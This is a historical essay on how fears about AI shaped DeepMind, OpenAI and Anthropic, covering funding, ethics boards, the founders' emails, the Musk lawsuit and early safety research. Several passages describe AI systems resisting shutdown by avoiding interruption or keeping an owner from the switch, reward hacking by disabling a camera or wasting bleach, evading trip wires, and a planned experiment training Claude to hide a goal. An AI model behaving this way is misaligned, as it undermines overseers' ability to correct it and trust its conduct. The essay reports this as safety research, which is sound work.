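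He used it to talk about chess. According to Business Insider, he told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested about 2.25 million dollars. Hodson gives about the same amount, £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised.

Thiel invested for reasons other than fear of AI. In a talk at the 2009 summit, he had said that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline. Jaan Tallinn, who was worried about AI, invested later and on a smaller scale. A comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn, puts his fund's eventual stake at about 1% and says that the fund took no part in the first round. The circle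 around the Singularity Institute therefore gave DeepMind access to money from people who were enthusiastic about AI as well as people who were worried about it.

Hassabis's early talk was about how to build AGI, and Hodson doesn't mention any warning in it. But Hassabis spoke at Bostrom's Oxford conference five months later, and may well have encountered the arguments of *Superintelligence* there.

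### The conditions of the sale

In 2013 DeepMind published results from a program that learned to play seven Atari video games with no instruction except to raise its score. It outperformed all earlier programs at six of the games and played three better than people could. Google bought the company weeks later, for half a billion dollars according to Khatchadourian or 600 million according to Hodson. DeepMind set two unusual conditions for the sale. Nobody could use its work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to general AI.

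Hodson reported in 2019, citing one anonymous person familiar with the deal, that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up. The agreement reportedly gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created, so Google could not take the technology on its own authority. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, but DeepMind kept the members' names secret and wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement. Hodson doesn't describe any meetings or decisions of the board.

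The founders had other reasons to want such terms. A board on which they held three seats would protect the public but also their control of DeepMind, and Hassabis had always insisted on keeping it independent and in London. Still, founders who wanted only autonomy could have asked for a guaranteed budget and control over hiring instead. The ban on military work ruled out possible customers, and a board with power over AGI makes sense only if the founders expected to build it and thought it might be dangerous. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*.

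Google's acceptance of the limit is weaker evidence of concern. Google wanted some of the best researchers in the field, who might otherwise have gone to a competitor, and it gave up nothing at the time by agreeing to a limit on technology that did not yet exist.

### How the attempts at independence ended

DeepMind's medical work tested how well it could keep its promises inside Google. Suleyman had set up a health division in 2016 and written that it would never link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services. He also appointed an independent panel to review its work. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017, and several people told Hodson that he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, replied that members had unusual freedom because they could speak publicly. In November 2018 Google took over the division, and DeepMind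 gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contracts would move without the hospitals' consent. The takeover angered employees in the division and seemed to Hodson to break Suleyman's promise.

The founders were meanwhile seeking more independence for the whole company. They considered several structures, including a legal form that non-profit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks had ended without a deal, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes this account from *The Wall Street Journal*.

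After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind. At about the same time, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. Mallaby thinks that the incentives to release models gradually crumbled once the public took to ChatGPT. Hassabis had believed in the danger of AI for years by then, but he still joined the race.

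In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a different kind of oversight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body modelled on the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of deception and of dangerous cyber and biological abilities. If the tests worked well, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. Most of the body's board would be independent of the industry, whereas the founders had sat on DeepMind's board. The proposal would also bind Google's competitors, so commercial interest could explain it as well as concern about safety.

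### Safety becomes a job

Safety was only a background activity in Legg's 2009 plan, but by 2016 DeepMind was publishing research on it. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote one early paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute. In the paper's example, a robot earns points for moving boxes, some of them outdoors, and its owner switches it off and carries it inside whenever it rains. Trips outdoors then earn fewer points, so the robot learns to stay inside. A more capable robot might learn to keep its owner away from the switch.

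Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choices, not as part of the world it is learning about, so the points it loses in the rain don't count against going outdoors. They showed that one common learning method, Q-learning, already works this way, because it estimates the value of the best available action even when the robot did something else. Another method, Sarsa, needs a small change because it learns from the actions the robot actually takes. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the override works. Their method removes a reason for the robot to resist the switch but doesn't make resistance impossible.

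Several people involved in this work had earlier ties to Legg, Bostrom's institute or the Future of Life Institute. Legg had thanked Orseau and other colleagues in his thesis eight years earlier. Jan Leike, one of DeepMind's first safety hires, had studied under Hutter, as Legg had, and then worked briefly at Bostrom's institute. Viktoriya Krakovna, another early recruit, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Allan Dafoe, whom the University of Oxford lists as head of the AI governance centre at Bostrom's institute, also moved to DeepMind.

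DeepMind also recruited outside this circle. The political philosopher Iason Gabriel taught at Oxford and had written about the ethical blind spots of effective altruism, the movement that has funded much AI safety work. In 2017 a friend told him he should apply for a job at DeepMind (Baird 2026, *There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?*). That year the company opened an ethics and society unit, with Bostrom as an adviser. Staff who work on ethics do not necessarily share Legg's fear of extinction, and some criticise those who do.

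In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a long paper on the safety of AGI, with about thirty authors, including Legg, Krakovna and Dafoe. They treated severe harm to humanity as a practical research problem. According to Fortune (2025), they also criticised Anthropic for putting too little weight on training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for concentrating too much on alignment research. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the work admirable but said that "much more is needed". The author list shows that the subject had a recognised place in the company, but it is a poor guide to the number of staff who work on safety, because it can include advisers and leave out engineers who test models before release.

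### The rest of Google

Google's leaders did not automatically adopt DeepMind's concern about AI. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was the DeepMind founders' most powerful supporter, and said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. He supported DeepMind out of enthusiasm for AI, and his disagreement with Musk about its dangers later contributed to the founding of OpenAI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sounded more worried. He told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that AI could be very harmful if people deployed it wrongly, and that this kept him up at night. That same month, Google announced the merger to speed up its work on AI.

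Some people elsewhere in Google knew the arguments early. Norvig had spoken at the Singularity Institute's conference in 2007, and Bostrom lectured at the company's headquarters in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, shared the worry about control. But this doesn't show what engineers working on search or advertising thought. DeepMind's separation from the rest of Google may have slowed the spread of its ideas, since many of its employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. Hodson also found current and former researchers at both companies who doubted that DeepMind's methods would lead to AGI, and so had less reason to fear the project's success.

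Staff who accepted that AI is dangerous were not always willing to challenge the company. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's campaign inside the company to keep its commitment against supporting autonomous weapons, at a time when the Pentagon was pressing AI firms for unrestricted military contracts. The writer spent several months asking people to act, including senior figures known for their concern about AI ethics and safety, and nearly all declined. This is a campaigner's account, and people may have had reasons that the writer did not accept. It also concerns weapons rather than loss of control. But the original terms of the sale had ruled out defence work, and twelve years later staff could not take that limit for granted.

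### What books contributed

*Superintelligence* can't have caused the concern that shaped the sale, because the book came out after it. Personal contact explains much more. Legg knew the Singularity Institute's work by 2008, the summit led to Thiel's investment, and Hassabis spoke in Oxford in 2011. Without these connections, the founders might still have built an AI company, but they would have been much less likely to ask its buyer for a board to control AGI.

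However, written work helped form those connections. Legg quoted Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion and used Ray Kurzweil as one of his sources for the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's popular books predicted that machines would overtake people within decades. Yudkowsky's writings on friendly AI circulated online long before Bostrom's book. These works gave Legg arguments and possible dates, but they don't explain why he entered the field, because he had already chosen AI research as his career.

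After 2014 Bostrom's book could have influenced DeepMind by persuading people to apply for jobs there, or by making AI safety more respectable among existing staff. The early safety researchers are poor evidence for the first effect, because Krakovna was co-founding an institute on the subject in the year the book came out, and Leike came through Hutter and through colleagues of Bostrom. A better test would be whether engineers who joined later, without such connections, had read the book before they applied.

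## The founding of OpenAI

A lawsuit has made public many of the private emails between OpenAI's founders, whereas DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google in secret. Elon Musk, who helped to start OpenAI in 2015, sued it in 2024, and each side has since released messages that help its case. OpenAI (2024) published its selection under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Both selections may leave out inconvenient messages, but the founders did not write the emails to persuade a jury.

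### Altman's blog posts

In early 2015 Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in new companies and advises them. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could kill people without hating them, just as people wash their hands without hating bacteria. It might simply need resources that people were using.

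In this post, Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic, and several of his arguments resemble Bostrom's. He repeated Bostrom's points about resources and survival, and warned that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". He also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

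Altman had planned to write only the second post, about what to do. He added the first after a few people read his drafts and he realised that readers needed persuading. He evidently took the danger more for granted than they did, but the post doesn't show what he thought before he read Bostrom.

In the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman said that superhuman AI was probably decades away and that working out what to do about it was very hard. He proposed regulation, which VentureBeat noted was unusual for him because he generally thought governments regulated technology too much. He wanted rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because the first superhuman machine would matter a great deal. Musk and Gates had spoken about AI shortly before, and Dataconomy's headline, *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), described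 him as joining a trend.

### From a question to a laboratory

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. It could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers and pay them as well as a start-up would, while a non-profit held the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's email from the court file.

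In his email, Altman moved quickly from the claim that nobody could stop AI to the conclusion that he should help build it. People who accepted the claim could also have tried to slow AI down, funded safety research elsewhere or pressed Google to be careful. Altman mentioned none of these options, although he promised to support all regulation. The email was short, and he may have considered them elsewhere.

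Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. The researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, which he hoped would reduce the conflict between profit and caution.

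Altman proposed a board of five to decide how to use the technology when the right course wasn't obvious. Its members would be himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose grant-making organisation was starting to fund AI safety. Three of the five had publicly recommended Bostrom's book within the past year. Altman may also have chosen the other four because they were very rich and the project needed money.

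Altman and Musk had been preparing a public letter on regulation. In March Altman had presented regulation as the main answer to the danger, but by June he was proposing to hold the letter back until the laboratory was under way, partly because he expected more people to support the letter then. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

By November the proposed board had shrunk to Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher they were recruiting from Google, with two outsiders to be added later. In an email that OpenAI later published, Altman said the bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk did not discuss the rule in his reply. He wanted more independence from Y Combinator, and thought an ordinary company with a non-profit organisation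 alongside it would probably work better. The emails show that the founders planned a safety rule, but not whether they ever used it.

Musk also thought the planned announcement of $100 million in funding would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Greg Brockman, an engineer and fellow founder, to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He eventually gave $38 million, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

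OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Three days earlier, Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. In the two opening paragraphs they drafted that day, they promised to benefit humanity and keep the power of AI out of the hands of a few, but did not mention extinction or loss of control. If the founders had been using fear of AI as advertising, the announcement would have been an obvious place to do it.

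The mission did help with recruitment, though. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. He told Musk that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side, and proposed raising each person's pay by 100,000 to 200,000 dollars a year. The founders gave everyone another 100,000 dollars the next day, so they evidently did not expect the mission alone to keep recruits from leaving.

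### The argument about openness

At the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a villain like Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the few who aren't, and that many AIs could contain a bad one in the same way.

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?*, on Slate Star Codex. He thought Levy and Altman both assumed that someone would be able to control a superintelligence. He imagined a different contest, between a Dr. Good, who tests a system for as long as safety requires, and a Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral works faster because he skips the tests, so Dr. Good can win only with a big advantage, such as having all the best researchers. Alexander argued that openness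 would undermine such an advantage, because Dr. Amoral could download Dr. Good's published methods and switch the system on while Dr. Good was still testing.

The argument rests on two ideas that Alexander took from Bostrom. The first is a fast takeoff, which Alexander calls a "hard takeoff", and the second is that control is difficult. Google Maps had a simple task and tens of millions of people had tested it, but it still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff. Google can correct the program, but a machine more capable than its makers might stop them from correcting it.

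Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if takeoff was slow and control was easy, because many people would then have AIs of similar ability. But he thought the benefit would be fairly small even then. People had once feared that Microsoft would use Windows to dominate the internet, but competitors overtook it. A government could also break up an AI monopoly, unless the AI grew too fast for it to react, but that would be a hard takeoff. Critics who expected a slow takeoff, such as Robin Hanson, had little reason to accept the argument.

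Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's leaders on 2 January 2016. Someone whose name is blacked out in the court documents wrote to Musk, warning that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The sender linked to the essay and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

Sutskever answered within the hour. He accurately summarised the argument that, if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was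 the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

The founders had thus agreed privately, three weeks after Altman's promise to Levy, that they might one day keep their methods secret, though they did not adopt a formal policy or set a date. In March, Brockman drafted answers for the magazine *Wired* that put the point more mildly, saying that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He also defended Altman's idea that many AIs of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, but admitted that OpenAI didn't have all the answers.

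This is good evidence that one of Bostrom's arguments reached OpenAI's management and affected its plans, though it arrived through a blog post and a critical email. The founders accepted the argument for secrecy, which was the easiest part for a company to accept because secrecy also protects it from competitors. Sutskever didn't reply to the essay's more awkward point that a race favours whoever tests least.

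### Rivalry and control

Musk repeatedly mentioned DeepMind in his emails from OpenAI's first months. In February 2016, when Brockman asked for advice on salaries, Musk told him to offer more, saying that OpenAI would lose to DeepMind without the best people. He said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The same week, he wrote that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months to attract talent.

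Safety and rivalry are hard to separate in such messages, because Musk thought a victory for DeepMind would itself be dangerous. The danger he described was that the wrong people would control AI, while Altman's blog post described the danger that nobody would control it. Bostrom's book covers both. A founder who worries mainly about the wrong owner has a good reason to build AI first, but one who worries about losing control has to explain why building it quickly would help.

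In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo listing four requirements for building safe AGI: the best AI results every year, an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, growth in staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. None was about making AGI safe. Sutskever argued that with enough funding OpenAI would have a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born", so he apparently thought a laboratory had to lead the field before it could make AI safe.

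Sutskever also expected AGI soon. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, researchers could wake up to find they had built it. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. He wrote this privately to people who already supported the project, although he was also asking them for a lot of money.

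The cost of hardware led the founders to discuss a for-profit company, and they then argued about who would control it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, so they objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

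They also questioned Altman's motives, asking him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he cared so much about becoming chief executive. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return within two or three years drive their decisions, and compared this to the attitude of AI experts who dismissed safety because they didn't really believe they would build AGI. The admission makes the email more credible than most, since it didn't help their bargaining position. The argument about dictatorship did help them, however, by giving them a principled reason to refuse Musk control. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and he left the board the following February.

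### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

On 28 April 2026, Musk testified in court that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015. Musk said that Page predicted AI would bring utopia, and that he worried Page wasn't taking the risks seriously.

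Other accounts disagree about the date. The New York Times (2023), whose sources included two people who were there, places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, California, in 2015. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* specifies his 44th birthday. In an extract published by TIME, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson describes a passionate debate between the two men at a birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Isaacson also says Musk raised the dangers of AI with Page almost obsessively during late-night conversations, so they may have had the same argument twice.

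Whether Musk and Page quarrelled at the party in 2013 or 2015, Musk must have been worried about AI before he could have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. Isaacson describes an earlier conversation in which Hassabis persuaded Musk that AI might be dangerous. Musk then invested five million dollars in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, and only afterwards told Page about the company. According to Fortune (2023), he later urged Hassabis not to sell to Google, saying that Page should not control the future of AI. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, before the book came out. The book could have influenced the quarrel only if it happened in 2015, by which time Musk had recommended it on Twitter and could have been repeating its arguments to Page.

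The later date also causes a problem for Musk's testimony. His 44th birthday was on 28 June 2015, after Altman had proposed the laboratory on 25 May and Musk had agreed to the detailed plan on 24 June. If the party took place around his birthday, the insult can't have given anyone the idea for OpenAI, though it may have made Musk more determined. The earlier date avoids this problem but leaves two years between the insult and the project.

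The emails from the time deserve more weight than the testimony Musk gave eleven years later, when he was suing the company. They support part of his story, because Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first and could expect Musk to agree. But neither Altman's email nor Musk's reply mentions Page. In April 2016 Musk sent *The New York Times* a statement about why he and the others had created OpenAI. He said that people should approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled it, but he didn't mention a quarrel.

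Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has given some support to Musk's description of Page. Semana's *Elon Musk reaccionó a una predicción de Larry Page* reports his memory of a 2015 meeting of DeepMind's ethics and safety board, which included Musk, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. At lunch, Page challenged Suleyman's attitude to other forms of intelligence and said that by the end of the century he would be exploring the galaxies at the head of a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself. This is another old memory, and it comes from an executive at one of Google's competitors. If it is accurate, Musk sat on the board that was supposed to oversee DeepMind's AGI in the same year that he helped to plan a competitor to DeepMind.

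### Musk v. Altman

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying a charity by turning it into a business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and more than $130 billion returned to OpenAI's non-profit arm.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Musk testified that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. He then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's concerns about AGI grew stronger whenever somebody else was in charge, but did not attack the concerns themselves. Musk also said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else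 had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

Altman testified on 12 May. He said the founders had felt that no single person should control AGI, as Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Brockman and Sutskever's email of September 2017 supports this, although they also expressed doubts about Altman's motives in it. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman also said that Musk had wanted his control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death.

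On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and they found that he had known about the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Under the instructions on the verdict form, they had to skip that question once they found that Musk had sued too late (Mondaq, 2026, a legal analysis in Chinese).

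Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. In July the judge appointed a mediator, with Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims still open (NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*). His companies have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, with a jury trial due to begin on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore does not officially settle whether the founders were sincere in 2015.

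### Another competitor in the race

People who feared AI had responded by founding another company to build it, and critics soon objected. Alexander heard from people in the field that competition was already intensifying, and thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation", a risky attempt by Dr. Good to get ahead. He hoped the founders knew something he didn't, but their emails give little sign that they did. The founders worried constantly about falling behind DeepMind, but Sutskever didn't mention how OpenAI might affect the speed of the race in his reply about the essay.

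The founders' answer in 2015 was that somebody would build AI anyway. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expanded on this answer, arguing that the benefits of superintelligence are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying. Stopping them all, they wrote, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail, "so we have to get it right."

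The founders' argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI could have prevented superintelligence by staying out. But the critics need only claim that the race would have been slower without OpenAI, leaving more time for safety work, and the argument doesn't address that. The founders also cite the growing number of competitors as a reason to take part, but OpenAI was one of those competitors and encouraged others.

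In 2017, OpenAI could hardly have sped up the race much, because large companies were already competing and had far more computing power. Sutskever estimated that year that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. By the end of 2022, OpenAI could speed up the race, as Google's hurried response to ChatGPT showed. By then, former OpenAI employees who shared the fear of AI had also founded Anthropic, another competitor.

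## Researchers who carried the ideas from Google Brain to Anthropic

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, two of Anthropic's seven founders, once sat at neighbouring desks at Google Brain. In 2016 they and four other researchers wrote a paper that gave engineers a way to work on the dangers of AI without believing in superintelligence. Amodei moved to OpenAI that year, and Olah joined him later. By early 2021 both had left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, and they had taken their approach to safety to both companies.

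### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It describes five problems and illustrates each with a robot that cleans an office.

Some accidents happen because a robot has the wrong goal. A robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room may cause a negative side effect, such as knocking over a vase, because its goal includes nothing about vases. In reward hacking, the robot scores well without doing the job. A robot that earns points when it sees no mess might switch off its camera, and one that earns points for using cleaning products might pour bleach down the drain.

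Other accidents happen because nobody can check the robot's work often enough. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but its owner won't want to answer a question about every object. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from a robot that receives only occasional answers.

Another problem, safe exploration, is how to keep a robot from doing harm while it learns. It should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The last problem, distributional shift, arises when the robot moves somewhere new, because habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

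Even the vase is hard to protect, because nobody can list every object that the robot mustn't break. A designer might instead penalise the robot for changing anything, by measuring how much the room differs from its original state. But then the robot would also try to stop people from moving things. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The designer then has to define "nothing", which is awkward if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing could mean dropping it.

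The robot that breaks the vase has the same flaw, on a smaller scale, as Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. Amodei and colleagues cited *Superintelligence*, but as an example of public debate that had focused on extreme scenarios. They argued that accidents can be studied without such scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They put Bostrom under the heading "Futurist Community" in their review of related work.

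### Making the subject respectable

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave engineers a starting point, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had not. For example, they could build a simulated room full of vases and test whether a program learned to avoid them.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also aimed to change colleagues' minds about safety. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic later published, one of them, evidently Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously at the time, so he and Amodei collected problems that most of them would accept as reasonable, and looked for credible co-authors at several institutions. He spoke to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing. In hindsight he doesn't think they chose the right problems, but he thinks they built a consensus that the subject was real.

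Google was happy to publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper thanks Google Brain for encouraging the authors, and the company announced it on its research blog, where Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review described Google as looking for a middle way. Publishing a warning that its products might wipe out humanity would have been awkward for Google, but preventing robots from breaking things also makes them better products.

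Those 20 conversations are unusually direct evidence of persuasion inside a technology company. However, the Google Brain researchers only had to agree that accidents deserved study, which even someone who thought Bostrom's book was nonsense could have done.

Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He told the Future of Life Institute that summer that he found their work "quite thought provoking", but that researchers should for now work on the kinds of system that already existed. He traced his interest in safety to his own work (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He had seen speech recognition programs fail on unfamiliar accents, and Google's photo software label Black people as gorillas. This modest account is fairly credible, because the institute would have welcomed more praise for Bostrom.

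The authors had closer ties to Bostrom's circle than the paper's tone suggests. One of them, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute programme that Musk had funded. They thanked Shane Legg and Viktoriya Krakovna of DeepMind for detailed comments. They also thanked Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, who that year named *Superintelligence* among the things that had changed his mind about AI.

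### What the cleaning robot left out

A cleaning robot is much weaker than its owner, who can see the broken vase and reprogram the robot. Bostrom worried about a system that behaves well only until nobody can correct it. Engineers might solve all five problems for office robots and still learn little about such a system. By contrast, a speaker from MIRI at an effective altruism conference that same year set out six problems that might arise specifically in highly capable systems, while assuming that these would resemble the machine learning systems of the day.

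Amodei and colleagues gave the harder problem some attention. They suggested leaving deliberate weaknesses, or "trip wires", that a system with good goals would not exploit. They conceded that a sufficiently capable system might recognize and avoid the trip wires while doing harm in less obvious ways. This is essentially Bostrom's treacherous turn, which they covered in one sentence without offering a solution.

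Amodei replied to this kind of objection in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). He found the argument that AI might threaten humanity plausible but hard to work on directly, so he proposed studying it in existing models. For example, a language model gets steadily better at predicting the next word as it grows, but some other abilities appear suddenly. A model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion succeeded 70 or 80% of the time. Researchers could study such jumps as a small version of the sudden change that people fear as AI nears human level, though Amodei said he didn't know whether the comparison would hold.

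Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a July 2023 meeting at Anthropic where Evan Hubinger proposed training a version of the company's chatbot, Claude, to hide a goal from its users. The goal was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, an old joke in the field. The team would then see whether ordinary training removed the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and former physicist, warned Hubinger not to assume that the deception would survive. Hubinger answered that if it disappeared, they might not have tried hard enough to create it.

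Once models were capable enough, researchers began running experiments on the part of the worry that the cleaning robot example left out. A model that engineers have trained to deceive may still differ from one that learns to deceive on its own. Kaplan told Vox that safety research depends on access to the most advanced models. Anthropic uses this argument to justify building them, which is a drawback of the approach.

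### From OpenAI to Anthropic

At OpenAI, Amodei started a safety team that also worked on making models bigger. The co-founders say they wanted to forecast AI's progress so that others would take safety seriously. They also needed capable models for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people judge a sample of a system's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and engineers use its predictions to train the system. This is one approach to the problem of scalable oversight, because people need to judge only a small share of the answers. The technique was also commercially valuable. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, so people who had joined the company to make AI safe helped to start the race that worried them.

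The co-founders mostly describe coming to work on AI through friends and striking results. Amodei kept showing Kaplan what AI models could do until Kaplan agreed they were very general. Another founder, then a journalist, plotted the improving scores of image recognition programs and later resigned to work in the field. A third already wanted to help with AI safety in 2016, but advisers told him he would need to be very good at decision theory, or that advanced AI wasn't coming. He joined OpenAI after people there told him an engineer could help.

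The founders have given several reasons for leaving OpenAI. In 2022 Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, told the Future of Life Institute that they wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and safety. Benjamin Mann, another founder, said more bluntly in an interview excerpted in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* that they felt safety wasn't OpenAI's top priority. In June 2026, according to Business Today (2026), Dario Amodei attributed the departure to a lack of shared vision and trust.

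Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of *The Wall Street Journal* found more personal reasons. Their 2026 article, which To Vima republished, draws on interviews with people at both companies and describes years of quarrels over power and credit. Amodei kept Greg Brockman off the language model project, and was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were meeting former President Obama without him. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman.

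Some of the quarrels were also about the dangers of AI. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered resigning. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that do safety research for the public good. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

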